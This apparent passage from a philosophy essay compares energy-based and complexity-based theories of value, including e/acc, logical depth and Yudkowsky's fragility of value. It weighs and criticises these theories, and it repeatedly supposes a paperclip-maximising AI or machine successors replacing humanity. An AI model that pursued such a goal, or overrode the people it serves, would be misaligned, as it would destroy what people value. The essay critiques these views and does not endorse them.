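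By 2026, Verdon was describing a range of futures, including genetically altered humans, people merged with machines, and machines with no link to humans. He expects all of them to happen and says he is "at peace" with that. This fits his attitude to his own death. He would like longer lives but opposes immortality, because he thinks a system whose members never die stops adapting, and he doesn't think he is "an optimum that needs to stick around forever". The founders apply the same reasoning to species, writing that if all our evolutionary ancestors had been afraid of new branches, our own form of intelligence would never have emerged.

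### Machines that want the wrong thing

On Manifold, Verdon said that people who fear dangerous AI project human traits onto machines and imagine them as greedy or quick to attack. He said that current systems have little or no interest in keeping themselves going, and that they start up, work from their notes and shut down again. He allowed that this could change, and thought that people who wanted to destroy the machines would then provoke the conflict they feared.

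None of this applies to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which resists interference without greed or fear. Verdon most fears that one government or company will control the most powerful AI, and he wants to spread capable AI widely so that no single system can dominate. That might well stop a lone paperclip maximiser, but it wouldn't make the competing AIs care about people, since companies and countries can keep one another in check without being kind.

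The accelerationist Lumpenspace gave a more direct answer in a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk. According to Shapira's *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, Lumpenspace doesn't care much about thermodynamics and says he is on the side of intelligence in general. Asked whether he saw much value in a universe tiled with tiny paperclips, he said, "Of course I don't". But he thinks it won't happen, because it would be "boring" and because more intelligent systems increasingly aim for more intelligence. He puts the chance that no biological humans will remain at around 30%, perhaps within two generations, and the chance that nothing of value will remain at close to zero.

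Shapira puts the chance of human extinction by 2050 at about 50%, but he accepts that our descendants might not be biological. He and Lumpenspace agree that machine successors could be good, but disagree about whether the ones we actually get would be. Shapira complains that people who are relaxed about being replaced end up endorsing whatever takes over, even something like a cancer.

Lumpenspace avoids that, at least in principle, because he says the paperclip universe would lack value. His argument is weak where it relies on boredom to prevent such a universe. An AI that makes paperclips has good reason to explore new alloys and new ways of mining asteroids, and it might never run out of interesting problems, all without tiring of paperclips. Boredom would prevent this outcome only if the AI found its final goal dull, and nothing in Bostrom's notion of intelligence gives a reason to expect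 that.

### The label without the physics

Many people who call themselves e/acc don't need to take a view on any of this. Verdon describes the movement as a thin framework from which others can develop more opinionated versions. He counts one of these, the programmer Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, as an attempt to find a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. The investor Joe Lonsdale presents e/acc as a cure for pessimism about technology that is compatible with religion and other ethical frameworks. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) is closer to the founders' view. Its writer, who calls himself a cosmist, agrees that we should align with the "will of the universe", but suspects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. If he is right, the founders can't yet derive the zombie claim from thermodynamics.

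Even the founders' practical programme doesn't depend on their physics. Fridman read out four goals from an earlier post: more energy, with nuclear fission as the likely short-term source; human flourishing through population and economic growth; artificial general intelligence; and transport to other planets and stars. Someone could support all four because cheap power, growth and new technology make people's lives better. That person, like Chaisson, would value energy for what it does for people, and would consider a solar system full of busy machines with nobody left to benefit a failure. It is less clear whether someone who measures progress by energy capture itself would agree.

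## Organized complexity as valuable in itself

The founders of e/acc leave it unclear whether energy capture is good in itself or only a sign of something good. By contrast, the philosopher Clément Vidal and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye argue in *Universal Ethics*, a 2019 book chapter, that organized complexity has intrinsic value, meaning value that doesn't depend on anyone using or enjoying it. Organized complexity is their name for structure that took a long computation to produce.

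In *Ethics and complexity*, Vidal and Heylighen say that ethics needs a Copernican revolution, a comparison that the e/acc founders also draw. Vidal and Heylighen want an ethics that any agent, whether a person, a robot, a piece of software or an extraterrestrial, could apply to any object. With a purely human-centred ethics, they write, we could not judge whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly found planet teeming with life. But not every agent able to apply their proposed ethics would want to follow it. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser could estimate the complexity of a forest and still turn it into paperclips.

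Ethical systems with this ambition go back at least to 1912, when the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald urged people to make the most of free energy and waste as little as possible. Vidal and Delahaye don't rule out that approach, but they think energy measures, including Chaisson's, leave out computation.

### Short programs and long computations

Computer scientists can encode a book, a photograph or a genome as a string of 0s and 1s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a universal computer U, a machine that can run any program:

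K(x) = length of the shortest p such that U(p) = x

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Choosing a different universal computer changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the string. A million zeros have a tiny K, because one line of code prints them. A million coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, almost certainly have a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the list can print it. So K is highest for pure noise. Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, point out that the information in a random list is useless, since any other random list would serve just as well.

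Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed logical depth in 1988 to capture the kind of complexity that K misses. The logical depth of a string is roughly the number of computational steps its shortest program takes to output it.

| String | Shortest program | Steps needed | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | "Print 0 a million times" | Few | Shallow |
| A million coin tosses | The list itself, with an instruction to print it | Few | Shallow |
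| The second million digits of π | "Calculate π, skip a million digits, print the next million" | More | Possibly deep |

The zeros are shallow because they are quick to generate, and the coin tosses because they are quick to copy. The digits of π look as random as coin tosses, but a short program can calculate them. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett says only that such digits may be deep, because nobody has ruled out a short program that produces them quickly. Vidal and Delahaye say without this caveat that the first million digits have a large logical depth.

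An output isn't deep just because a slow program produced it. A program could calculate for a year and then print a thousand zeros, but a shorter program could print the same zeros immediately. This is why the AI in the useless computation case stores only results that have no shortcut.

Judging an object by a program that nobody ran makes sense if the program indicates how the object probably arose. Delahaye and Vidal give the example of a walker who finds a million binary digits of π engraved on a tree trunk. The odds of those digits arising by chance are 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the walker should suspect that someone, or some process, calculated π. Bennett treats the shortest program that produces an object as its most plausible explanation, and the program's running time as the length of the object's most plausible history. A fossil is deep because it contains evidence of a long evolution. An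 old rock may not be deep, even though its isotopes show its age, if a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history.

Bennett's full definition adds a significance level, because the shortest program may have close rivals. Suppose that the shortest program for x has 1,000 bits and runs for a year, and that another has 1,003 bits and takes a second. The simple definition makes x a year deep, although the quick origin is almost as plausible. To measure how plausible it is, Bennett imagines a monkey typing random bits into the computer. Each extra bit halves the chance of typing a given program, so the monkey hits on the quick program one-eighth as often as the slow one. On Bennett's definition, x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

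P_t(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

Here P(x) is the chance that random typing produces x, and P_t(x) is the chance that it does so within t steps. If these two programs are the only ones that matter, the ratio is 1/9, so x is a year deep with 3 bits of confidence but not with 4. At 20 bits, quick programs would account for less than a millionth of the chance of getting x. Bennett's 2012 blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* gives a related version in which every fast program for x must be compressible by at least s bits. He describes those bits as ad hoc assumptions that a quick origin would require.

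Nobody can compute logical depth in general, since a string that looks random might be the output of a short program that no one has run for long enough. Vidal and Delahaye accept this and hope for approximations like those of Kolmogorov complexity that spam filters already use.

Another objection is that some organized things may be shallow in Bennett's sense. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) points out that an object's organization can lie in its Kolmogorov complexity instead of in a long computation. A novel might be an example. If nothing much shorter than the text generates it, a near-shortest program may be little more than a compressed copy that unpacks quickly. Bennett would look for evidence in the text of the long history behind it, but whether that evidence makes the string deep is a mathematical question that the novel's quality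 doesn't settle.

### Why deep things take time

Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He illustrates this with a flask of sterile broth. Adding one bacterium hardly changes the broth's free energy but greatly increases its organized complexity. As the bacterium's descendants fill the flask, free energy falls a great deal, but organized complexity barely changes, because copying a deep object adds almost no depth.

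Vidal and Delahaye overstate the law when they say it could have refuted spontaneous generation, the old idea that living things arise from lifeless matter in a few days, before anyone did an experiment. The law limits steps of computation, and a flask contains an enormous number of molecules interacting at once. Turning a limit on steps into a limit on days would require knowing how much computation matter performs, and they themselves say in their 2016 paper that nobody has satisfactorily developed the link between computation and physics.

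Bennett also drew a conclusion that makes depth awkward to use as a standard of value. He picked up a ring pull from a beer can and argued that it was probably nearly as deep as the civilisation that had made the beer, since nothing else was likely to have produced it, and that it had probably made the ground under it nearly as deep too. When a fellow physicist asked how the ring pull compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, Bennett answered that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". He also suggested that not much depth is ever destroyed, because deep objects leave traces in their surroundings.

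This is reasonable as a claim about evidence, since an archaeologist from another planet could learn from a ring pull that metalworking, factories and drinkers had existed. But it is hard to accept as a claim about worth, because nobody would think saving the ring pull nearly as urgent as saving the palace. If Bennett is right that little depth is ever lost, there would also be little wrong with most destruction under an ethics based on depth.

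### Preserve, augment, promote

In Vidal and Delahaye's ethics, people should preserve existing organized complexity, augment it, and "recursively promote" whatever preserves and augments it.

They justify preservation partly by the effort that deep things took and partly by their possible uses. For example, mathematicians studied non-Euclidean geometry long before physicists needed it for relativity. They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that destroying one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last copy. But preserving what a thing does may be enough. Little is lost when vacuum-tube computers disappear, because newer machines can perform the same operations.

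They also discuss tables of prime numbers, which were major publications in the nineteenth century. Since computers can now regenerate them quickly, they say the right decision has changed from keeping the tables to deleting them. But logical depth counts steps, and the shortest program for a table of primes takes as many steps now as it would have in 1850. Each step now takes less time and effort for the people who want the table. So their advice changed with the table's value to its users, even though its depth stayed the same.

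Augmenting complexity means building on earlier work, since the slow growth law rules out making deep things quickly from scratch. The third imperative extends the theory to things that aren't deep themselves. Vidal and Delahaye place a mathematician's proving a theorem at level 0, publishing it in a book at level 1, founding a library to hold the book at level 2, and helping a government that taxes people to fund libraries at level 3. On the same grounds they value a library's security system, the Earth's climate and energy, which people need to build anything complex. Energy is thus valued as a means to another end, roughly as it is in Chaisson's practical advice.

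### Killing, endangered species and works of art

Vidal and Delahaye argue that each person is a unique product of genes, learning and experience. They conclude that a person's logical depth is very high, even if nobody can measure it, and that killing destroys it. Injuring someone is bad, in their view, because it damages the person's structure or makes them less effective.

However, Vidal and Delahaye concede in their earlier paper that a body has almost the same computational content at the moment of death as it had when alive, because it has the same history. If so, killing destroys little at first, and most of the loss comes when the body decays. Someone who killed a person and preserved the body perfectly would keep nearly all of that content. Vidal and Delahaye can reply that killing breaches their other two imperatives, because the dead person will no longer create or support anything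 complex. But then much of the wrong in killing someone depends on what that person would have produced, and killing someone with little left to contribute would be less wrong.

They notice a similar problem in comparing people, since they say a strict reading would give a genius more value than an average person. They recommend equal rights anyway, because anything else would cause serious social and political difficulties and because equality suits democracy and social efficiency. These are sensible reasons, but they justify equality only as a useful policy, whereas most people who believe in it think each life matters equally in itself. They also say that if totalitarian societies proved better at preserving and creating complexity, "then they should be preferred", though they think democracies do better.

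The theory gives special weight to endangered species because extinction destroys complexity that nobody could recover. An animal that is one of millions matters less than one of the last few, as in the story of Noah's ark, where God orders Noah to save at least a pair of each kind. Many conservationists would agree. But this view conflicts with the argument about killing, because there are over eight billion people, who share most of their genes and much of their history. If additional members of a common species add little, the reasoning that protects the last pandas only weakly protects any one person.

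Vidal and Delahaye argue that we value a work of art largely for its rich structure, and they say this richness is what we love about music. They grant that someone may choose an airport novel over a prize-winning one, but think the same reader could still prefer to save the prize-winner if only one last copy could survive. Minimalist art is a harder case, because a plain white canvas has little structure. They answer that the complexity may lie in the new relations that the work sets up with the world. That may be true, but whether critics find such relations will depend on whether they already admire the canvas, so the judgment comes from their taste rather than from the complexity measure.

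They rank happiness below structure. They say pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive and reproducing, which means preserving their organized complexity. They add that stress reduces fertility and that happy people tend to build richer lives and relationships. In their view, people have good reasons to pursue happiness, but it shouldn't be the foundation of ethics, and they suggest that utilitarians could maximise organized complexity instead. Verdon explains pleasure and pain in much the same way. Both accounts explain why creatures feel pain, but they don't show that pain is bad only for that reason. Hospices relieve dying patients' pain even though it no longer helps the patients survive and relieving it may preserve no structure.

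### Five ways to add it up

Maximising organized complexity in the world requires a way to combine the complexity of its parts. Vidal and Delahaye divide the universe into components C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ, which could be people, countries or galaxies, and set out five possible goals. LD stands for logical depth. The last two columns of the table apply these goals to an invented choice between two ways of stocking two libraries. In option A, each library has a copy of the same book, with a depth of 10. In option B, one library has a book with a depth of 20 and the other has a pamphlet with a depth of 1.

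| Goal | Maximise | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | LD(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) | about 10 | about 20 |
| Additive | LD(C₁) + LD(C₂) + … + LD(Cₙ) | 20 | 21 |
| Egalitarian | minimum of LD(C₁), …, LD(Cₙ) | 10 | 1 |
| Elitist | maximum of LD(C₁), …, LD(Cₙ) | 10 | 20 |
| Product | LD(C₁) × LD(C₂) × … × LD(Cₙ) | 100 | 20 |

The plus sign in the global formula joins the components into one object, whose depth is then measured, so the second copy in option A adds almost nothing. In the additive formula, the plus sign adds the components' depths, so both copies count in full. Vidal and Delahaye describe the product, which economists associate with the mathematician John Nash, as a compromise between the egalitarian and elitist goals.

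They don't choose between the five rules. They say that each has arguments in its favour and that any theory of value faces the same choice. Someone who wants to maximise happiness, for example, must also decide between the total, the average and the happiness of the worst off. They also note that information, unlike oil, can be shared with almost no loss, so different rules may suit different goods.

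The comparison with happiness is fair only up to a point, because two equally happy people have twice the happiness of one, whereas two identical deep objects together have about the depth of one. The choice between the additive and global rules therefore decides whether copies add any value, and an AI that filled space with copies would score far higher under the additive rule.

The additive total also depends on how one divides a system into components, and the mathematics doesn't determine which division is right. Bennett notes that a small fragment of a deep system can contain evidence of the whole system's depth, and that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history. Counting a person as one component adds their depth once, while counting each of their cells separately adds something close to that depth trillions of times.

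### Depth in a ledger

Vidal and Delahaye cite Bitcoin's blockchain, the public record of all transactions in that currency, as a concrete link between logical depth and intrinsic value. To add a block of transactions, computers must find a number that passes a mathematical test, and the only known way to do so is to try enormous numbers of candidates. A program that lists the passing numbers can rebuild the record quickly, while one that omits some and searches for them again is shorter but much slower, so the record can count as deep. Vidal and Delahaye say this depth makes the blockchain almost impossible to forge.

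The example supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. People want a record that is hard to forge, and they value the computation because it provides one. If every user abandoned Bitcoin tomorrow, the record would be just as deep, but it is hard to see what would still be good about it. The same doubt applies to the useless computation case, which has no users from the start.

### Floridi, Gnoli and Solis

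The philosopher Luciano Floridi had earlier proposed an information ethics in which information is valuable in itself. Gnoli (2015), in *The value added of organized information*, points out that this gives everything intrinsic value, since anything contains information in some form. The philosopher Philip Brey questioned the idea in a 2008 article, *Do we have moral duties towards information objects?* Even someone who accepts such duties needs a way to choose between objects, because valuing everything doesn't settle whether to save a manuscript or a pile of gravel.

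Vidal and Delahaye think that Floridi's definition of semantic information as well-formed, meaningful and truthful data causes too many difficulties to support an ethics. They cite Pieter Adriaans, who has criticised Floridi's theory. Their own measure, logical depth, avoids these difficulties because it is purely mathematical and makes no reference to anyone who understands the string. For the same reason, it cannot be used to determine whether anything in the string matters to anyone.

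Gnoli, writing for a conference on knowledge organization, keeps Floridi's starting point and ranks things by Bennett's measure. He describes matter, life, minds, civil society and cultural heritage as successive levels, each built on the ones before and each logically deeper. He considers the deepest things the most valuable because nobody could recreate them without repeating the whole path. He gives the highest value to collective knowledge and to personal experiences, whether shared aloud or written in diaries. Minds therefore rank high in his scheme because of the history behind them. But Bennett's ring pull shows that this history can also leave its mark on something with no mind, so ranking by level and ranking by depth can give different results.

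In *Complex-Information Ethics Theory* (2022), the physician Ken Solis proposes a theory close to Vidal and Delahaye's but without their measure. He holds that the good is whatever perpetuates or enhances "net positive, deep informational artifacts and relevant processes". He gives intrinsic value only to complex systems, such as organisms, ecosystems and societies. He counts a system as complex if it has many interacting parts with no central control, needs a flow of energy, organizes itself, and behaves in ways that nobody could predict from its parts. Books, flags and microprocessors fail this test, so he gives them only instrumental value, which depends on what they mean to someone or how rare they are.

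Solis objects that nobody can find the shortest program for a real object, and that a symphony doesn't organize itself. He also argues that a microprocessor has high depth only if one counts the depth of its designers, which would make it more complex than they are. This last objection assumes that depths add up. On Bennett's account, an object can carry evidence of its makers' history without being deeper than that history, which is why he called the ring pull nearly as deep as a civilisation.

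Solis argues that complex systems have intrinsic value because without them there would be no moral agents and so no ethics. But being necessary for something doesn't make a thing valuable in itself. Concert halls need electricity and plumbing, and concertgoers value both only for what they make possible.

Solis's most useful addition is the phrase "net positive". A complex system loses its claim to protection if it needlessly harms others, or if it is a simple one that does great harm to more complex ones. His examples are smallpox and the plague bacterium. Vidal and Delahaye treat a murderer similarly, weighing the murderer's complexity against the danger to other people and to society. Solis's condition would count against an AI that took apart a living planet. It is less clear that it would count against one that took apart Mercury, which has no life to harm, and built a self-organizing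 network of machines that meets every item on his checklist.

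## Value as dependent on minds and what they care about

A network of machines made from Mercury could meet every item on Solis's checklist with nobody inside it and nobody outside it to benefit. Many people would call it worthless for that reason alone. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a whole society of this kind. It has advanced technology and structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but it contains no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He calls it an uninhabited society and compares it to a Disneyland without children. (A 2004 paper of his on evolution had already asked whether competition might lead there.)

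Chaisson, Verdon, and Vidal and Delahaye would all find plenty to measure in this society. It uses a lot of energy, both in total and per gram, and its machines may hold the results of centuries of computation. If it still seems worthless, all three measures leave out something that matters.

Energy and complexity measures would also stay the same if experience were removed. Suppose that at midnight everyone in a city of ten million stops having experiences, while their bodies carry on exactly as before. The trams still run, and surgeons finish their operations. The city has the same mass and draws the same power, so its energy rate density hasn't changed. A complete record of its structure would have the same logical depth. Yet most people would think that something terrible had happened, perhaps as bad as ten million deaths.

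Many philosophers deny that this could happen, because they think an exact physical copy of a conscious city would have to be conscious. Bostrom's society doesn't depend on exact copies, since its machines may work very differently from brains. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a particular kind of processing can accept that some very capable machines would not be conscious.

The philosopher G. E. Moore offered a counterexample to the idea that a world without experience has no value. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. It's hard to know what this shows, because readers compare the two worlds by picturing them, which supplies the viewer Moore wanted to leave out. He had dropped the view by 1912, and even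 in 1903 he thought that states of consciousness, such as affection and the enjoyment of beauty, were by far the most valuable things we know of.

### What one omission can cost

So far in this report, minds have mattered because things can go well or badly for them. They may also matter because they set the standard for what counts as good. Yudkowsky relies on this second reason in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, where he claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.

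Yudkowsky supports the claim by removing one value at a time. A mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom would find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind with every human value except a concern for experience would make real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks any one of these omissions would ruin the future, but he doesn't claim that every possible omission would.

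Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not get bored. Boredom pushes people to find better options, but efficient agents explore only as much as it serves their goals. Someone exploring efficiently during a fortnight in a new town might try several restaurants in the first week and return to the best one every night in the second. People often want a change even when they expect the new place to be worse, and he regards this taste for novelty as a quirk of human evolution. He expects most agents that maximise something to settle on the best option they have found and repeat it. If he is right, Lumpenspace can't count on boredom to keep a superintelligence from making paperclips.

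The LessWrong community calls the background assumption *complexity of value*, the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short set of rules captures them. Fragility is the further claim that losing even a small part of the rules could lead to results most of us would find unacceptable, just as dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% like your friend. If values are complex in this sense, power divided by mass is far too short a formula to express them. Length doesn't make a rule right, though, since a list of coin tosses also has high Kolmogorov complexity.

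Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) reconstructs an argument, known as extremal Goodhart, for why small errors matter so much. Two standards can agree over the options people normally face and disagree over the much larger range that a powerful optimiser can search. For example, higher energy use per person tends to go with longer lives and more schooling among today's countries, so a government choosing between ordinary policies might do quite well by picking whichever led to the most energy use. An AI using the same rule to choose among all physically possible arrangements of the solar system would pick the one that uses the most energy, and there is no reason to expect that arrangement to contain schools.

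Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that every slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. Someone would first have to explain when and why the two standards diverge. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific kinds of small difference. Deleting all concern for experience is a drastic change, even if that concern takes up only one line in a list of values. Caring about novelty 5% less than people do might be almost harmless.

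The case against the complexity measures doesn't need the stronger claim, however. Neither energy rate density nor logical depth includes any term for experience, friendship, freedom or pain, so neither is a slightly mistaken version of human values.

### Bliss on repeat

Not everyone who rejects the measures agrees with Yudkowsky about boredom. According to total hedonism, a world's value is its total pleasure minus its total pain. A total hedonist with a limited supply of matter should therefore find the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and fill space with copies of it. Some writers call this imagined material hedonium. A universe filled with it would be nearly as monotonous as the stack of paperclips, but the hedonist has to welcome it as the best outcome physics allows. Yudkowsky considers it one of the futures in which value has been lost.

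People Carlsmith knows disagree about this. He says several of his friends endorse endlessly repeated bliss, or bliss in an experience machine, which would give its user any experience without the corresponding reality. He also knows people who are less convinced than Yudkowsky that moral importance is closely tied to consciousness. So people who think value depends on minds disagree about which minds matter and why.

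The hedonist differs most sharply from Vidal and Delahaye over copies. Under their global rule, a trillion identical objects have about the same depth as one, but the hedonist would count a trillion identical happy minds as a trillion times better than one, provided that identical minds have separate experiences. Bostrom argued in a 2006 paper that two brains in exactly the same state contain two experiences, not one. A hedonist who thought there was only one would see no added value in the copies and would have to look for variety instead.

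Pluralists think pleasure matters but isn't enough. They may want people to have friendships, understand the world or achieve difficult things, and they usually want lives to differ from one another. Yudkowsky's list includes enjoyable experiences that don't simply repeat, are about something beyond pleasant feelings, and involve learning, discovering and choosing freely. A pluralist can object to hedonium because the minds in it never meet anyone or discover anything.

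The inert tiling would be just as worthless to hedonists and pluralists if every paperclip were different. If the AI gave each of its 3 × 10²⁶ clips a different random bend, the stack would contain more variety than any rainforest, but pluralists want variety in the lives that people lead. Hedonists object that nobody feels anything, and that objection would disappear if each clip were replaced by a blissful mind, even if all the minds were identical.

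If the AI itself enjoys the paperclips, hedonists would have to count its pleasure, and people who think getting what you want is good for you might count its satisfaction. That could give some value to the period in which the AI is making clips. It would add no value after the AI had turned its own machinery into clips, because nobody would be left to be pleased with them.

### From a trend to a goal

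Even if everyone in this camp agreed on what is valuable, a defender of the measures might reply that the universe's growing complexity over 14 billion years already settles the matter. The classic response comes from David Hume, who observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals describe how things are and then, without warning, begin to conclude how things ought to be. He wanted them to explain this step. Facts about what happens do not imply a conclusion about what should happen unless they are combined with a premise about what is good.

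Verdon moves quickly from physics to value on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he says that the laws of physics imply a future that is statistically "better and grander". Physics might imply a grander future, if that means one with more energy flowing through larger structures, but it can't imply a better one without some view about whether those things are good.

In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist T. H. Huxley, a leading defender of Darwin, accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but noted that immoral feelings had evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Explaining how we came to have both kinds of feeling doesn't tell us which to act on.

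Huxley also warned against taking "fittest" to mean "best", because the fittest organisms are only those that suit the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Anyone who took survival as the standard would have to call that an improvement. He thought that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process. In an introduction published the following year, he compared civilisation to a garden, which soon reverts to scrub if the gardener stops work.

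Someone could object that Huxley exaggerates the conflict, since evolution also produced sympathy and cooperation, and gardeners are as natural as weeds. But the argument from trends would still fail, because if the garden and the scrub are both natural, naturalness gives no reason to prefer either.

In 1903 Moore criticised Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher whose theory of evolution closely resembles the modern story about complexity. Spencer held that everything from stars to societies develops from a uniform, loosely connected state to a varied and tightly integrated one, and he described good conduct as more evolved conduct. Moore accused him of the naturalistic fallacy, which is treating "good" as just another name for some natural property, such as being pleasant or highly evolved. The problem is that we can sensibly ask whether a more evolved society is also better, whereas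 it makes no sense to ask whether a bachelor is also unmarried.

Moore also complained that Spencer never made clear how evolution relates to goodness. In some passages Spencer seems to think that conduct is better because it is more evolved. In others he seems to think that pleasure makes conduct good, and that evolution matters because it tends to produce pleasure. Verdon is unclear in a similar way, sometimes treating energy use as the goal and sometimes as a sign of how well civilisation is doing.

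Later philosophers found a weakness in Moore's test. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Goodness might likewise turn out to be organized complexity, although the words don't mean the same thing. So Moore's test shows at most that this claim isn't true by definition. Someone who makes the claim needs evidence, as the chemists did, and it isn't obvious what would count as evidence for a claim about value.

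### The comparison with gravity

Verdon sometimes argues as though he needed no such evidence. When Fridman asked whether people should be wary of organising civilisation around an equation, Verdon answered with his comparison between thermodynamics and gravity.

We all obey gravity, but this tells us very little about what to do. A climber who holds on obeys it as fully as one who lets go, and engineers use the law of gravity to design aeroplanes that stay up. If thermodynamics is like this, a society that shuts its power stations obeys it, and so does one that builds a Dyson swarm around the Sun. The second law holds in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer the swarm.

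Verdon's more careful claim, that the physics gives only a statistical tendency, leaves open whether we should resist that tendency. Rivers tend to flood their plains, which is a good reason to plan for floods but no reason to help cause them.

Pessimists and regulators are a further problem for Verdon, because they are also products of the universe, and thermodynamics governs them as strictly as it governs start-up founders. Huxley's remark about the thief and the philanthropist applies here too. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon describes the movement as a counterweight, says that the real optimum lies somewhere between centralisation and decentralisation, and adds that he would support work on AI safety if nobody else were doing it. That is a sensible way to think about policy, but it requires judging how much growth and caution a civilisation needs, and he can't derive that judgement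 from a law that operates regardless of what anyone decides.

The comparison does support the modest conclusion that if groups that use more energy usually displace those that use less, anyone who cares about the future should take this into account, even if they dislike it. Hendrycks worries about AI for much the same reason. People who agree that this competitive pressure exists can still disagree about whether to welcome its results.

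### Fit with what people already value

Vidal and Delahaye mainly argue that organized complexity fits what people already value, not that people should increase complexity because the universe does. They say there is still a huge debate about how far evolution should inspire ethics. In their view, a universal ethics should first be able to justify the values that human societies share. They cite research finding that all societies condemn murder, theft, rape and lying, and prize health, wealth, friendship, honesty, safety, freedom and equality. They argue that their imperatives lead to many accepted values, including protecting endangered species and preserving scientific theories.

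This kind of argument is better because it supplies the evidence that Moore's critics need. Moral philosophers often test a principle against considered judgements in the same way, sometimes revising the principle and sometimes the judgement. But if agreement with our judgements counts in favour of a measure, disagreement must count against it.

Vidal and Delahaye use this test against rival measures. They object that a painting has no energy flowing through it, so it would have zero complexity on Chaisson's measure, and zero value for anyone who used that measure as a guide to worth. They reject a measure based on the solar energy that went into making a thing, because an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy to produce and isn't especially complex. They also note that a modern microprocessor does about a million times as many operations with the same energy as one from forty years earlier,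 an improvement that a pure energy measure misses. These are good objections, but they work only because readers already think that paintings have value and that ingots aren't especially complex.

An opponent can therefore ask them about the useless computation case. If a memory full of unwanted results has great logical depth and we think it worthless, it counts against their ethics in the same way that the painting counts against Chaisson's. They could reply that our judgement about the memory is mistaken. People do sometimes give up a judgement when it conflicts with a theory that explains many others. But someone who likes energy rate density could then say the same about paintings, and the argument from the painting would lose much of its force.

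The familiar cases can't show whether depth is valuable in itself or only when it matters to someone, because nearly all of them combine great depth with minds. People wrote the books, composed the symphonies and discovered the theories that Vidal and Delahaye cite, and other people enjoy or use them. Even an endangered frog can probably feel something. To tell the two claims apart, we need cases where depth matters to no one, and the silent swarm and the useless computation are designed to be such cases.

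The claim that value depends on what matters to someone also explains why people stopped keeping tables of prime numbers once computers could regenerate them, and why relieving a dying patient's pain is worthwhile. Depth handles both judgements badly. But some cases are awkward for the claim. Many people feel that it would be wrong for the last person alive to burn down the remaining forests for fun, even if no conscious animal lived in them. Someone who ties all value to minds must explain that feeling away, perhaps by saying that the act shows something ugly about the person. Depth accounts for the feeling more easily, which counts in its favour.

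### The charge of parochialism

Defenders of the measures can also reply that human judgements are suspect here, because people are parochial and so think a future without anyone like them is worthless. Vidal and Heylighen call for a Copernican revolution in ethics, complaining that traditional frameworks are anthropocentric and can't deal with ecological problems or new kinds of agent. Vidal and Delahaye picture morality as a series of widening circles, from the self to the family, the nation, humanity and living things, with complexity at large as the outermost circle.

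Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, expressed a current version of this attitude in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed us because humanity has no single government or agreed view about how to run the world, researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He described this as a stage in a cosmic history that went from dust to stars, planets, life, and now entities that living things design. He thought we could choose to see these entities as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

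The first part is a forecast, and none of its steps implies that the succession would be good. Sutton's case for welcoming it relies on the comparison with offspring, and he also thinks it is rather aggressive to insist that the future develop as we want. Parents who tried to fix every detail of their children's lives would be bad parents, but parents are glad that their children will outlive them partly because the children have lives to enjoy. A couple would not be narrow-minded to refuse to replace their daughter with a machine that would earn more and win more prizes but felt nothing. Sutton also said that he would want any succession to be voluntary, which already gives weight to what people care about.

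In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like us and pursue pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and that he expects such a future if things go right. He objects to a future of paperclips because nobody in it would be pursuing anything strange or wonderful. He adds that wanting a diverse and surprising cosmos is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser lacks, so people who abandon human values to be open-minded give up their reason for being open-minded.

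Energy and complexity measures also contain human preferences, though fewer of them. Copernicus could take the Earth out of the centre because astronomers could test his model against observations of the planets. Someone who takes human judgement out of ethics needs another source of evidence, and measuring energy flow or computation time doesn't show that either is valuable. Chaisson divided energy flow by mass partly so that a flower would rank above a star, and Vidal and Delahaye chose logical depth, which is based on computation time, partly because it ranks a symphony above noise.

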